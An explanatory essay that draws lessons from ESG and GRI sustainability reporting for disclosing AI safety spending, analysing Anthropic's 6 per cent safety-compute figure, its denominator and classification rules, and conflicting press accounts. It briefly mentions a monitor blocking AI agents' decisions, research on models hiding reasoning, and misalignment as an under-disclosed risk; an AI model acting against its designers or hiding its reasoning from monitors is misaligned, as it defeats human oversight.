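# What ESG and sustainability reporting teaches about disclosing AI safety spending

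## What sustainability reporting is, and why it is compared with AI safety spending

Sustainability reporting, often called ESG reporting, is the practice of publishing an account of a company's environmental, social and governance performance. An oil company might report how many tonnes of carbon dioxide its refineries emitted in a year, how many workers were injured and how many directors are independent of management. Companies began publishing such reports voluntarily in the late 1980s. *AI-Related Risk*, a paper by Witzel and Bhargava (2023) for the Canadian think tank CIGI, cites a 2021 count in which more than 90 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index published one, though the quality of the data varied considerably.

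AI developers have started to publish similar figures about safety spending, meaning the money, computing power or staff time they devote to making their systems safe. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). Anthropic defined and calculated the figure itself.

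Sustainability reports and reports on AI safety spending both respond to the same problem, which is that people outside a company want to know how much it does about a harm, but only the company holds the records. Anthropic acknowledges this in its summary of *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which begins by stating that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. In November 2026, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come primarily from the companies.

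Inviting in a reviewer solves only part of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms of the review let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they rested on redacted material, but readers have little means of testing them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could accelerate other developers, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

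### The vocabulary of reporting

*Reporting criteria* are the written rules that define what a figure includes and how a company calculates it. An oil company's carbon figure, for example, depends on whether the criteria cover only the fuel the company burns itself or also the fuel its customers burn. Without criteria, nobody can say that a figure is wrong, because nobody knows what it was meant to include.

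*Materiality* is the test of what a company has to report. Under *financial materiality*, the company reports whatever could influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Witzel and Bhargava give the example of Google, whose shares fell nine per cent in a day in February 2023, a loss of about $100 billion in market value, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. Under *impact materiality*, the company reports its significant effects on people or the environment. A factory that drains a village's wells has to report this even if the villagers can never make it pay. The two tests give different results when a company causes harm that costs it nothing, and many of the harms people worry about from AI could be of this kind.

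*Assurance* is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether reported information follows its criteria. It does not assess the performance being reported, such as whether a company uses too much water. Assurance is modeled on the financial audit. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) explains that a standard-setting body writes the guidelines, an independent certified professional evaluates the business against them, and the audit reviews claims that management has already certified. A practitioner who gives *limited assurance* on a company's water figure reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. A practitioner who gives *reasonable assurance*, the stronger level and the one comparable to a financial audit, concludes that the figure is fairly stated.

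*Greenwashing* means giving a misleadingly favourable picture of environmental performance. A detergent maker greenwashes if it advertises a bottle as recycled when the plastic is new. It also greenwashes if the bottle is recycled but the label doesn't mention that the detergent kills fish.

### True figures that mislead

The false claim about the bottle is easier to deal with, at least in principle, because an inspector can compare it with the facts. The true claim would pass that check. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model the true kind of claim, in what was to their knowledge the first economic analysis of greenwash. They use the word only for selective disclosure, in which a company publishes positive information about its environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the negative, and so creates an overly positive image. They treat deliberate falsehood separately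 because activists typically complain about accurate information presented out of context.

For example, the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment systems, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where state law required the systems.

The second example comes from a voluntary American register of greenhouse-gas reductions. Electric utilities that took part reported reductions for 1995 to 2003 while their actual emissions rose, and utilities that stayed out cut theirs. This was legal because participants could report on single projects without reporting emissions for the whole company. The fault lay in the reporting criteria, so an assurance practitioner who checked each project against the programme's rules could have found every entry correct.

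In the model, a firm has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r* and is worth *u*, or fails and is worth a smaller amount, *d*. Before any news arrives, investors value the two together at 2(*ru* + (1 − *r*)*d*). The manager learns each result early with probability *θ* and may publish or withhold it, but cannot fake it. Investors do not know which results the manager has learned.

That last assumption matters most. If investors knew that the manager had both results, they would read silence as bad news, and hiding a failure would gain the firm nothing. When the manager might not know a result, silence is ambiguous, and hiding a failure can raise the firm's valuation. As an invented example, suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, *r* and *θ* are both one half, and investors expect managers to publish successes and withhold failures. A manager who knows of one success and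 one failure publishes only the success. To investors, the other activity may have failed (probability 1/2) or succeeded without the manager learning of it (probability 1/4), so they put its chance of success at one in three. They value the firm at 1.33 when it is worth 1.

Lyon and Maxwell then add to their model an activist who scrutinises firms that report only good news and punishes those that turn out to have hidden bad news. This pressure deters greenwash, but it also leads firms with poor expected performance to disclose more, while firms with good expected performance may stop disclosing at all. Plausibly, a firm with a good reputation stops because it gains little from announcing another success and risks attack by doing so.

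They also find that a high-quality environmental management system, which gives managers better information, makes greenwash less attractive to firms with poor expected performance. Outsiders have less reason to excuse a firm's silence when they know it keeps good records. By the same logic, requiring AI developers to log their research computing by purpose could do some good even before anyone had to publish the logs.

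This is a theoretical model, and its activist follows a fixed rule, whereas a real campaigner would choose targets strategically. The evidence it tries to explain is mixed, since some studies found that more polluting firms disclose more and at least one found the opposite. The behaviour itself is well recognised, though. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) also describes firms that disclose relatively benign impacts to seem transparent while masking their true performance. An AI developer could do this with an accurate spending figure, for instance by reporting its spending for a week when several large safety experiments happened to be running.

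### Inputs, activities and outcomes

A figure can also be accurate and fairly chosen but still measure the wrong thing. *Input* measures count the resources that go into an effort, such as money, computing power and staff hours. *Activity* measures count what people did with those resources, such as the tests they ran. *Outcome* measures count the harm that occurred or that the company avoided. For a cruise line, the budget for treatment plants is an input, the number of water samples tested is an activity, and the volume of untreated sewage that reaches the sea is an outcome.

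Safety spending is an input, whichever of its three forms a developer reports. Inputs are practical to report because payrolls, invoices and computing logs already exist and a third party can inspect them. But spending does not guarantee a result. A developer may spend heavily on research that leads nowhere, or may need to spend more than a rival because its models are more dangerous. One input can also be a poor measure of another. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic calls computing power an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

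Activity measures are no easier to interpret. In the same disclosure, Anthropic said that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses decisions it should block.

Sustainability reporting can often rely on outcomes, because a company can measure its emissions and count its injured workers. AI safety has some measurable outcomes too, such as recorded incidents. But much safety research aims to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, and a claim to have prevented one depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. This is the main reason to take an input figure such as spending seriously, despite its faults.

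### Chronology

Witzel and Bhargava give the dates of the International Sustainability Standards Board's (ISSB) founding and its first draft, and Goodman gives the dates of the 2022 European directive and the American climate rule.

- Late 1980s: companies publish the first voluntary environmental reports.
- 1992: the US Energy Policy Act provides for a voluntary register of greenhouse-gas reductions.
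- 1997: the Global Reporting Initiative begins work; its first guidelines follow in 2000.
- 2013: India passes its law on company spending for social purposes.
- 2014: the EU adopts its first directive on non-financial reporting by large companies.
- 2020: the EU adopts its Taxonomy, a classification of green activities.
- November 2021: the IFRS Foundation, the parent body of the board that writes international accounting standards, announces the ISSB.
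- March 2022: the ISSB releases its first draft standard.
- December 2022: the EU adopts the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, with reporting to start in 2024.
- June 2023: the ISSB issues its first two final standards.
- March 2024: the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopts a climate disclosure rule.
- 2025: the European Commission proposes to cut back the 2022 directive, and the SEC stops defending its climate rule in court.

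### Who has compared ESG oversight with AI

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made the comparison in its March 2024 AI accountability report, whose principal author was Goodman. The agency had requested public comments and received more than 1,400. The report's eight recommendations include guidelines for AI audits, standard disclosures about AI systems, independent evaluation of high-risk systems and conditions on government contracts. As described in the executive summary, none of the eight involves extending ESG reporting to AI or asking developers what they spend on safety. Goodman uses "accountability inputs" to mean things like documentation and evaluations, not resources.

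NTIA discusses ESG in a chapter on models from other fields, which it also published separately as *Human Rights and ESG Assessments* (2024). A company may be unable to establish what happened at every supplier, so ESG evaluators look at its process and expect it to attest to its best efforts, for instance through audits of its own supply chain. The chapter's most useful suggestion is that AI evaluations might likewise appraise processes "when outcomes escape measurement". A safety spending figure would suit such an appraisal because it is partial evidence of effort.

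The agency acknowledges that methods for holding companies to account on ESG are less mature than those of financial accounting, and that ESG disclosure was not designed to evaluate AI. Standards may also vary too widely for the results to mean much, and the chapter quotes an academic warning that ESG certifications risk becoming "cheap talk". It adds that ESG auditing became more standardised as stakeholders demanded clarity and governments required or rewarded better reporting. The recommendations are not binding because the agency only advises the executive branch, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). The Trump administration has since taken a different direction on AI policy, according to a March 2026 update to Werner's *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (2024).

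Witzel and Bhargava want sustainability standards to cover AI. Both work for NuEnergy.ai, an AI-governance firm that Bhargava runs, so they have a commercial interest in demand for such reporting. They make eight recommendations to the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), including that it add AI-related risk to its global standards, agree a definition of AI with stakeholders, and combine general disclosures with industry-specific ones. Each company would publish a statement of context saying whether it develops AI, buys it or hosts it for others, and its duties would depend on its role. Companies that use only low-risk AI would have lighter reporting duties. The remaining recommendations are to adapt the board's draft questions to AI and to check existing industry standards for gaps. The paper's sample questions for developers cover training data, staff qualifications and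 the energy used in training, but not how much a developer devotes to safety.

The paper acknowledges that no prevalent ESG framework had standards designed for AI when it was written, and it covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. It also considers only financial materiality, which it treats as the best place to start given the ISSB's focus on investors, while accepting that other stakeholders have a claim to information too. That is a serious restriction for safety spending, because work that mainly protects people who own no shares in the developer might not count as financially material. The Bard error easily counts because it cost shareholders a great deal of money, although the chatbot's wrong answer did the public little harm.

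## Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research compute

Anthropic published the 6 per cent figure on 17 September 2026, in a post proposing that AI developers measure how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, how well people oversee the AI agents that do it, and how a company divides up its computing power. The safety figure is an example of the third measure. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and a slowdown would be hard to check without knowing where the computing power goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the post discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Either policy would need a figure that outsiders could track over time.

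### How the calculation works

The figure is the share of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development that went to safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026, the dates given in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Neither the total nor the safety portion should include the computing power Claude uses to answer customers' questions, because serving customers is not research.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference to the reported figure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and gives an example. The example company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on research that makes models more capable, 4 per cent on research that does not, and 4 per cent on classifiers that check customers' use of the product for abuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle.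 If the company treats the second kind of research as its safety research, it could truthfully report that safety takes 4 per cent of all its computing power, or 6 per cent of its research computing power (4 out of 68). If it also counts the classifiers, it could report 8 per cent of the total.

To calculate the numerator, a company has to sort its research jobs by purpose. An experiment to find out whether a model hides its reasoning is clearly safety work, and a run that trains a larger model is clearly capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is harder to classify, because it makes the model both less likely to do something its user did not want and more useful to paying customers. When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, as Soni reported, and for this reason it calls its figures conservative.

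Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 6 mainly serve safety, 4 serve both purposes equally and 90 mainly serve capability. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6 per cent. It would be 8 per cent if the company split the shared work evenly, and 10 per cent if it counted all of it as safety.

However, the rule applies only when a job serves safety and capabilities equally. Somebody still has to decide whether it does or whether it leans slightly towards safety, and a company that wants a higher figure could put many jobs in the second group. Dean and Larsen would remove that judgement by counting work with any capability benefit as capability work, but this creates other difficulties.

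### Strengths and gaps

The disclosure is better than a bare claim to take safety seriously. It has dates, a denominator and a rule for doubtful cases, so people can argue with it. The 6 per cent is a share of all Anthropic's research computing, so the company could not have raised it by reporting only its best projects. The American electric utilities did report selectively in this way, with their single projects.

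Anthropic also plans to publish the measurements regularly. This could be the most valuable part, because even a biased figure can show a trend. If Anthropic's method always misses a third of its safety work, a doubling of the true share will still appear as a doubling. That holds only if the company keeps the same method or recalculates the old figures when the method changes. In November, ETV Bharat quoted Sam McCandlish promising a further report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress inside Anthropic, its standing against its own safety policy and new safety measures. That report may repeat the compute measurement, but he did not promise an updated figure.

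The most obvious gap is that the figure covers only one week, less than 2 per cent of a year, and Anthropic chose which week. AI companies' use of computing power varies over time, because a large training run can occupy many chips for weeks and then end. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing power a week for safety research and 94 for capability research. If capability research falls to 50 units when a training run finishes, the safety share rises from 6 per cent to nearly 11 per cent without any increase in safety research.

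This could easily happen at Anthropic, which delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay would raise the safety share while it lasted, unless the company gave the spare chips to other capability research. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pace, so a higher figure next year might reflect a slowdown in capability research, more safety research or both. Publishing the amounts as well as the percentage would let readers tell these apart.

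Anthropic also classified the projects itself, although it plans to have outside evaluators, working inside the company, monitor metrics like these. Dean and Larsen suggest a cheaper check that could accompany an audit. Each report would describe perhaps 30 of the projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If readers found a project to improve Claude's coding among them, they would have reason to trust the total less. They also suggest a report every two weeks covering the whole period, so that the company could not choose which week to report.

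### What the 12 per cent refers to

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 per cent, and journalists have described it in incompatible ways. Soni, reporting for Reuters, described the safety share as "rising to 12%" for research carried out by AI itself. Business Today and Mint appear to read it the same way. EconoTimes instead reported that AI-driven research made up about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research computing, which would mean the figure isn't about safety. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reports that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources go to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

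An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose a company uses 2,000 units of computing power in a week, 1,000 of them for research. For the Reuters reading, suppose also that AI-driven research uses 300 of those 1,000.

| Account | What the 12 per cent describes | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Soni | Safety's share of AI-driven research computing | 36 units of safety work |
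| EconoTimes | AI-driven research's share of all research computing | 120 units of AI-driven research, for any purpose |
| Ghaffary | The upper end of safety monitoring's share of all computing | 240 units of safety monitoring |

Bloomberg's version is the least likely. It covers only one kind of safety work, monitoring AI agents, and gives a share of all the company's computing, while the other accounts give shares of research computing. In the example, even Bloomberg's lower figure of 6 per cent comes to 120 units for monitoring alone, twice the 60 units that all safety research would use at 6 per cent of research computing.

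The other two are harder to choose between. Three outlets support the Reuters reading, but all three summarised the same post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mint's wording shows how the confusion could arise: "For AI-driven AI R&D, the share was about 12%." This could mean safety's share of AI-driven research or AI-driven research's share of the total. One reason to favour the second reading is that a company considering a limit on the computing power available to AI research agents would want to know how much they use now.

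The Reuters reading can be correct only if AI-driven research uses at most about half of all research computing. If safety takes 12 per cent of the computing used for AI-driven research and 6 per cent of research computing overall, then with any larger share, AI-driven safety work alone would exceed 6 per cent of the total. "AI-driven" would therefore need a fairly narrow meaning. Anthropic rates its research on a scale of automation, and by August Claude led 26 per cent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. The work in the larger group would fit the Reuters reading only if it used much less computing power than its share of the work suggests.

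The difference matters for policy. If Reuters is right, AI-driven research is more weighted towards safety than the rest of Anthropic's research, which is mildly reassuring as AI takes over more of the work. If EconoTimes is right, the 12 per cent measures how much computing power AI-driven research already uses, and some people would want that number to be low. A rise to 20 per cent next year would be good news if Reuters is right, but possibly bad news if EconoTimes is. Companies that report under a shared standard can still mislead people, but a standard would at least define the numerator and denominator of each figure and give it a name that journalists could copy. The 6 per cent is safer to rely on, because Reuters, Mint, Business Today and EconoTimes all describe it the same way.

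### Why 6 per cent does not give an amount in dollars

Six per cent of Anthropic's reported 2025 computing cost of $7.33 billion is about $440 million, but this is not an estimate of what Anthropic spent on safety.

The 6 per cent comes from a week in July 2026, so it doesn't cover the same period as Anthropic's 2025 spending. By then the company was spending much faster. The Indian Express reports computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic therefore spent more in the quarter that included the sample week than in the whole of 2025. The July 2026 percentage also doesn't show how the company divided its computing power in 2025.

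Using the third-quarter bill would fix the period but not the denominator, because the bill also covers running Claude for customers. A better calculation would be

safety computing cost = total computing cost × research's share of that cost × safety's share of research cost.

Nearly $10 billion a quarter is about $750 million a week. If research accounted for 25 per cent of the bill, 6 per cent of the research cost would be about $11 million for the week. If research accounted for 75 per cent, it would be about $34 million. The estimate depends mostly on research's share of the bill, which is not part of the 6 per cent disclosure.

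Even then, the calculation assumes that 6 per cent of the computing power costs 6 per cent of the money. Companies use several kinds of chip at different prices. Suppose safety researchers use 60 hours on old chips that cost $1 an hour, and capability researchers use 940 hours on new chips that cost $2 an hour. Safety has 6 per cent of the chip-hours but only about 3 per cent of the cost. Weighting the hours by how much work each chip can do, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would give a third figure. Prices can also change within a single contract. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, but different fees while the capacity is being built up, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

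Even a correct figure for computing costs would leave out salaries. If safety researchers use less computing power per person than their colleagues, as Anthropic's caveat about human expertise suggests, then safety's share of the payroll is higher than its share of computing power, and 6 per cent understates the company's safety effort. Reporting staff time as well would help show the size of the understatement.

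### Safety in the prospectus

The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) is the natural place to look for an amount in dollars, because a prospectus must give investors the information they need to judge a company, including audited accounts. Reuters saw a version in September and reported that it gave no amount for safety research. Anthropic made the filing public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

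The prospectus discusses risks at length. In the September version, the risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body and the description of the business took up 48, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warns in the public filing that AI-assisted research could make its models more capable faster than the company can develop safety measures to match, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. The company also describes its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks, but adds that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). These warnings mainly protect the company from later complaints that it didn't tell investors about the risks, and they don't help anyone work out how much Anthropic is doing about them.

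The filing does include some amounts connected with the public good, but they are not safety spending. Hindustan Times reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society, which is different from research on making Claude safer. Anthropic will also give 5 per cent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. This is a gift of shares rather than a research budget, and it would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic*, which appeared after the IPO.

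Anthropic may say little about its safety spending partly because of investors. After a close reading of the company's public filing, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, the company has conflicting incentives, because a high safety figure looks good to people who worry about AI but may look to shareholders like money that could have gone into a better product. Shareholders might also welcome safety spending that prevents an expensive accident, so they do not always give the company a reason to say little.

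Investors did notice when other numbers were missing. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* called this perhaps the most unusual omission. Anthropic supplied a total of $895.4 billion in its amendment of 2 November. The empty table made the gap easy to see. A prospectus has no customary table for safety spending, so a company can omit it without leaving a visible blank.

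### Measures from other developers

Anthropic suggested that other AI developers could regularly publish comparable measurements, while accepting that no standard method exists. OpenAI has since published a different kind of measure, the trend in its models' perplexity during pretraining, and proposed it as a way to track the pace of development, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The trend could show how quickly models are improving, but not how OpenAI divides its resources between capability and safety. OpenAI has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. These are closer to an outcome measure, and a company could publish them in full without revealing what it spends on prevention.

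Outsiders can supply part of what the companies leave out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how the organisation estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research and for running their models. The estimates cover the computing power each company uses rather than owns, because some developers mostly rent their chips. Such estimates could supply a rough denominator for each company. The numerator, the computing power used for safety research, is much harder to estimate, because outsiders cannot tell a safety experiment from any other experiment without the company's own records.

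If a rival publishes a safety share, people will immediately compare it with Anthropic's 6 per cent. A rival that reported 10 per cent might be doing two thirds more safety research in proportion to its size, or it might divide its work exactly as Anthropic does but count as safety all the work that serves both purposes equally.

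## The Global Reporting Initiative: detailed standards, voluntary use

In the mid-1990s, companies that reported on the environment each chose their own measures. Readers could hardly compare one report with another, and a company could pick whichever reporting system made it look best. AI developers would have the same problem if several of them published the share of their spending that goes to safety today. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) began in Boston in 1997 to try to give all companies reporting on the environment one system.

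Robert Massie and Allen White founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). Massie was president of Ceres, a coalition of investors and environmental groups, and White worked at the Tellus Institute, which advised Ceres. *The rise of the Global Reporting Initiative* (Brown, de Jong and Lessidrenska, 2009) reconstructs GRI's history from its archives and interviews with participants. Massie and White wanted environmental information to be as consistent as financial accounts and to serve communities and campaigners as well as shareholders. Within a year they widened the scope to social and economic matters. They presented a draft in March 1999 and published the first official guidelines in June 2000.

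GRI's founders had little money and no power to compel anyone, so they offered companies and campaigners something each wanted. They told companies that the guidelines were a friendly, voluntary alternative to regulation and an efficient way to handle requests for information. They promised campaigners that their issues would get a regular place in business reporting. No government agency except the UN Environment Programme sat on the first steering committee, because the founders did not want GRI to look like a regulator. GRI planned to supply the language for reporting and leave others to define, certify and audit good performance.

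This won over many large companies, but Brown and colleagues report that small companies found the guidelines too complicated, and that investors and campaigners found the resulting reports too loosely standardised and kept doing their own research. One interviewee from the financial sector thought that reluctant companies would prefer not to report at all or, failing that, to choose from "the greatest possible number of reporting systems", to which GRI had added another.

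### How a company uses the standards

GRI revised the guidelines in 2002 (G2), 2006 (G3) and 2013 (G4), then replaced them with separate standards in 2016, according to IAS Plus' *GRI — Global Reporting Initiative*. Separate standards are easier to update. The consolidated set from GRI (2021) includes a tax standard from 2019 and a new waste standard from 2020, alongside many that had not changed since 2016.

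GRI's *Our vision and mission* describes three kinds of standards. Universal standards apply to every company that reports, topic standards cover subjects such as energy or corruption, and sector standards are for particular industries. A company uses impact materiality to choose its material topics, then reports the information specified in the matching topic standards. For example, a brewery in a dry region would probably choose water, while a software company in the same region might not.

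A company that reports "in accordance with" GRI has to go through this whole process, publish a content index that lists the disclosures and where to find them, and give reasons for any it leaves out. A company that reports "with reference to" GRI can use only selected standards to report particular information, such as its energy use.

If AI developers had standards like these, the content index might be the most useful part. If it had a line for safety spending, a missing figure would be as easy to see as the empty table in Anthropic's prospectus. Letting developers choose their own material topics would be a weakness, because each would decide whether it had to cover, for example, losing control of its models.

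### The environmental spending indicator

GRI's guidelines used to include an indicator similar to safety spending, "total environmental protection expenditures and investments by type" (EN30 in G3 and EN31 in G4). The breakdown by type would in principle let a reader distinguish money spent cleaning up a spill from money spent preventing one.

The reason for collecting the figure was to compare it with results. Wikirate's *Environmental Protection Expenditures (G4-EN31-a)*, an entry in a public database of company disclosures, explains that spending data set against data on environmental performance shows how effectively an organisation uses its resources. Suppose a smelter spends $10 million on filters and cuts its sulphur emissions by 5,000 tonnes, or $2,000 a tonne. The next year it spends $20 million and cuts them by another 4,000 tonnes, or $5,000 a tonne. The spending figure alone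 makes the second year look twice as good, but the smelter got less for its money. (The last tonnes may simply be harder to remove, so this need not mean that anyone wasted it.)

An AI developer that doubles its research on deceptive models has no measure like tonnes of sulphur to divide its spending by. It could publish its spending next to a count of safety incidents, but the count might rise because the research helped the company notice more of them.

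GRI appears to have dropped the spending indicator when it moved from guidelines to standards. GRI's *What is different from G4* explains in general terms that some disclosures were merged or moved to reduce duplication and make the text flow better. Because these reasons are editorial, the indicator's disappearance is weak evidence that spending figures don't work. GRI also needed the indicator less than an AI template would, because it still had standards on emissions, water and waste that measure results directly.

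### Application levels

G3 also introduced application levels. A company declared its report to be at level C, B or A depending on how much of the guidelines it covered, and added a plus if an outside party had assured the report. Level A, the most demanding, required the company to address every core indicator and those for its industry, or explain why it had left one out.

The letters described how much a company disclosed. A mining company with a terrible accident record could earn an A by reporting it in full, while a much safer rival that published less might get a C. But people are used to letters as marks, and GRI's *G4 Exposure Draft* acknowledged concerns that some readers took the levels for an opinion on the report's quality, or even a measure of the company's sustainability performance.

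GRI therefore dropped the levels in G4. Companies could instead prepare a report under a "core" or a "comprehensive" option, according to IAS Plus' *GRI updates sustainability reporting guidance* (2013). GRI also stopped awarding a plus for assurance, as Cohen notes in a comparison of the two versions. The new names are harder to mistake for grades. Anyone who designs a label for AI safety reports should expect the same misreading, since a developer with an A for the completeness of its spending report would have an incentive to advertise the A.

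### What the highest-rated reports left out

The top level was unreliable even as a sign of full disclosure. In *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, Boiral (2013) checked 23 reports on 2007 from energy and mining companies, all at level A or A+, against the news. His team looked for damaging events from that year, such as spills, explosions and conflicts with local residents. They counted only events that fell under a GRI indicator and that at least two independent sources had covered. They found 116 and looked for each one in the company's own report.

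The companies clearly reported 10 per cent of the events and left out 54 per cent altogether. They mentioned the remaining 36 per cent or so, but too vaguely or one-sidedly for a reader to understand what happened. Boiral's abstract gives the result as 90 per cent "not reported", which is accurate only if those mentions count as unreported.

BP was one of the clear cases, stating that it had paid a $12 million fine in Alaska. RWE, a German utility, was more evasive. The European Commission was investigating it for abusing its dominant position in the gas market, but in its report RWE stressed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run the distribution networks. Newmont, a mining company, faced accusations that its Yanacocha gold mine in Peru had contaminated drinking water and violated indigenous people's rights. Newmont omitted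 the accusations and said the mine had a reputation as a human rights leader.

The pictures were no more balanced than the text. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, had 86 spills in 2007, but the photograph of a spill in its report showed a training exercise. Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, reached A+ with a 12-page report.

The study covers only one year and two industries that attract a lot of bad press, and deciding whether a company described an event takes some judgement. Some of the events were accusations that nobody had yet proved. Boiral's sources for two of the events that Shell omitted date from 2008, so the company may have had few settled facts to report for 2007. He also didn't examine reports at lower levels or reports that didn't use GRI, so the study can't show whether GRI made companies more or less candid than they would otherwise have been. It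 does show that a company could claim the top level and leave out most of its bad news.

Third-party audits don't seem to have solved this. *GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (2018) examined five years of reports from 21 energy companies at level A or A+ and found significant departures from GRI's requirements in 86 of the 93 audited reports.

An AI developer could likewise publish a correct and detailed breakdown of its safety spending in a report that omits the worst incident of the year. Boiral's method, counter accounting, would suit AI well because researchers can use it without access to the company. They could list a year's incidents from news stories and court records, then check which ones each developer had reported.

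### What large companies disclose about AI risk

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, looked for omissions in what companies publish about AI. They checked for 24 kinds of AI risk rather than for past events. Their sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 more chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company.

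A language model read the passages that mentioned AI and marked any that acknowledged one of the 24 risks. A human reviewer then checked the result for every company and every risk. To be counted as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that it existed or was relevant, not describe any action to address it.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70. The estimate combines the largest 100 with a random sample of 100 from the other 900, so each sampled company represents nine. The published percentages imply that 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged no risk, which gives 32 + 9 × 65 = 617 companies out of 1,000. Many of the 1,000 neither develop AI nor depend on it much, so it may be reasonable for some of them not to mention AI risk.

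Failing to acknowledge misalignment is harder to excuse in companies that build general-purpose AI. Of the 13 such companies in the top 100, 11 (85 per cent) acknowledged that AI can discriminate against people. Only 2 (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users, or against ethical standards. One more company would have raised the second figure to 23 per cent, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 11 and 2 is large.

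The study probably understates how much developers say about misalignment, for two reasons. It covers only listed companies, which in December 2025 excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, the documents developers publish about individual models, which are a natural place to discuss misalignment. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies tell investors and the general public than of what they tell other AI researchers.

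The same pattern appears across the whole sample. In a companion survey, 272 experts judged how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030, and their ratings had no clear relation to how often companies acknowledged the risk. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that competition between developers could lead them to neglect safety, although the experts considered this one of the most severe risks. Companies may be hiding what embarrasses them, as Boiral's mining companies seem to have done. They may also write about the risks their lawyers know, since discrimination has been a legal problem for employers and banks for much longer than misalignment has been a problem.

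Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely gave enough detail to link it to a particular risk. A single total for safety spending also doesn't show which risks the money addressed. Anthropic's 6 per cent could have gone mostly to preventing the misuse of Claude or mostly to research on misalignment, and someone who worries about only one of these needs to know which.

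### What a voluntary AI template could achieve

Voluntary standards can be useful even when some reports are dishonest, because a shared vocabulary makes those reports easier to criticise. By 2008, almost 80 per cent of the sustainability reports from the world's largest companies used GRI's guidelines, according to a KPMG survey that Boiral cites. His own study depended on the guidelines, because he could show that Shell had left out something it should have reported only if GRI had an indicator for it.

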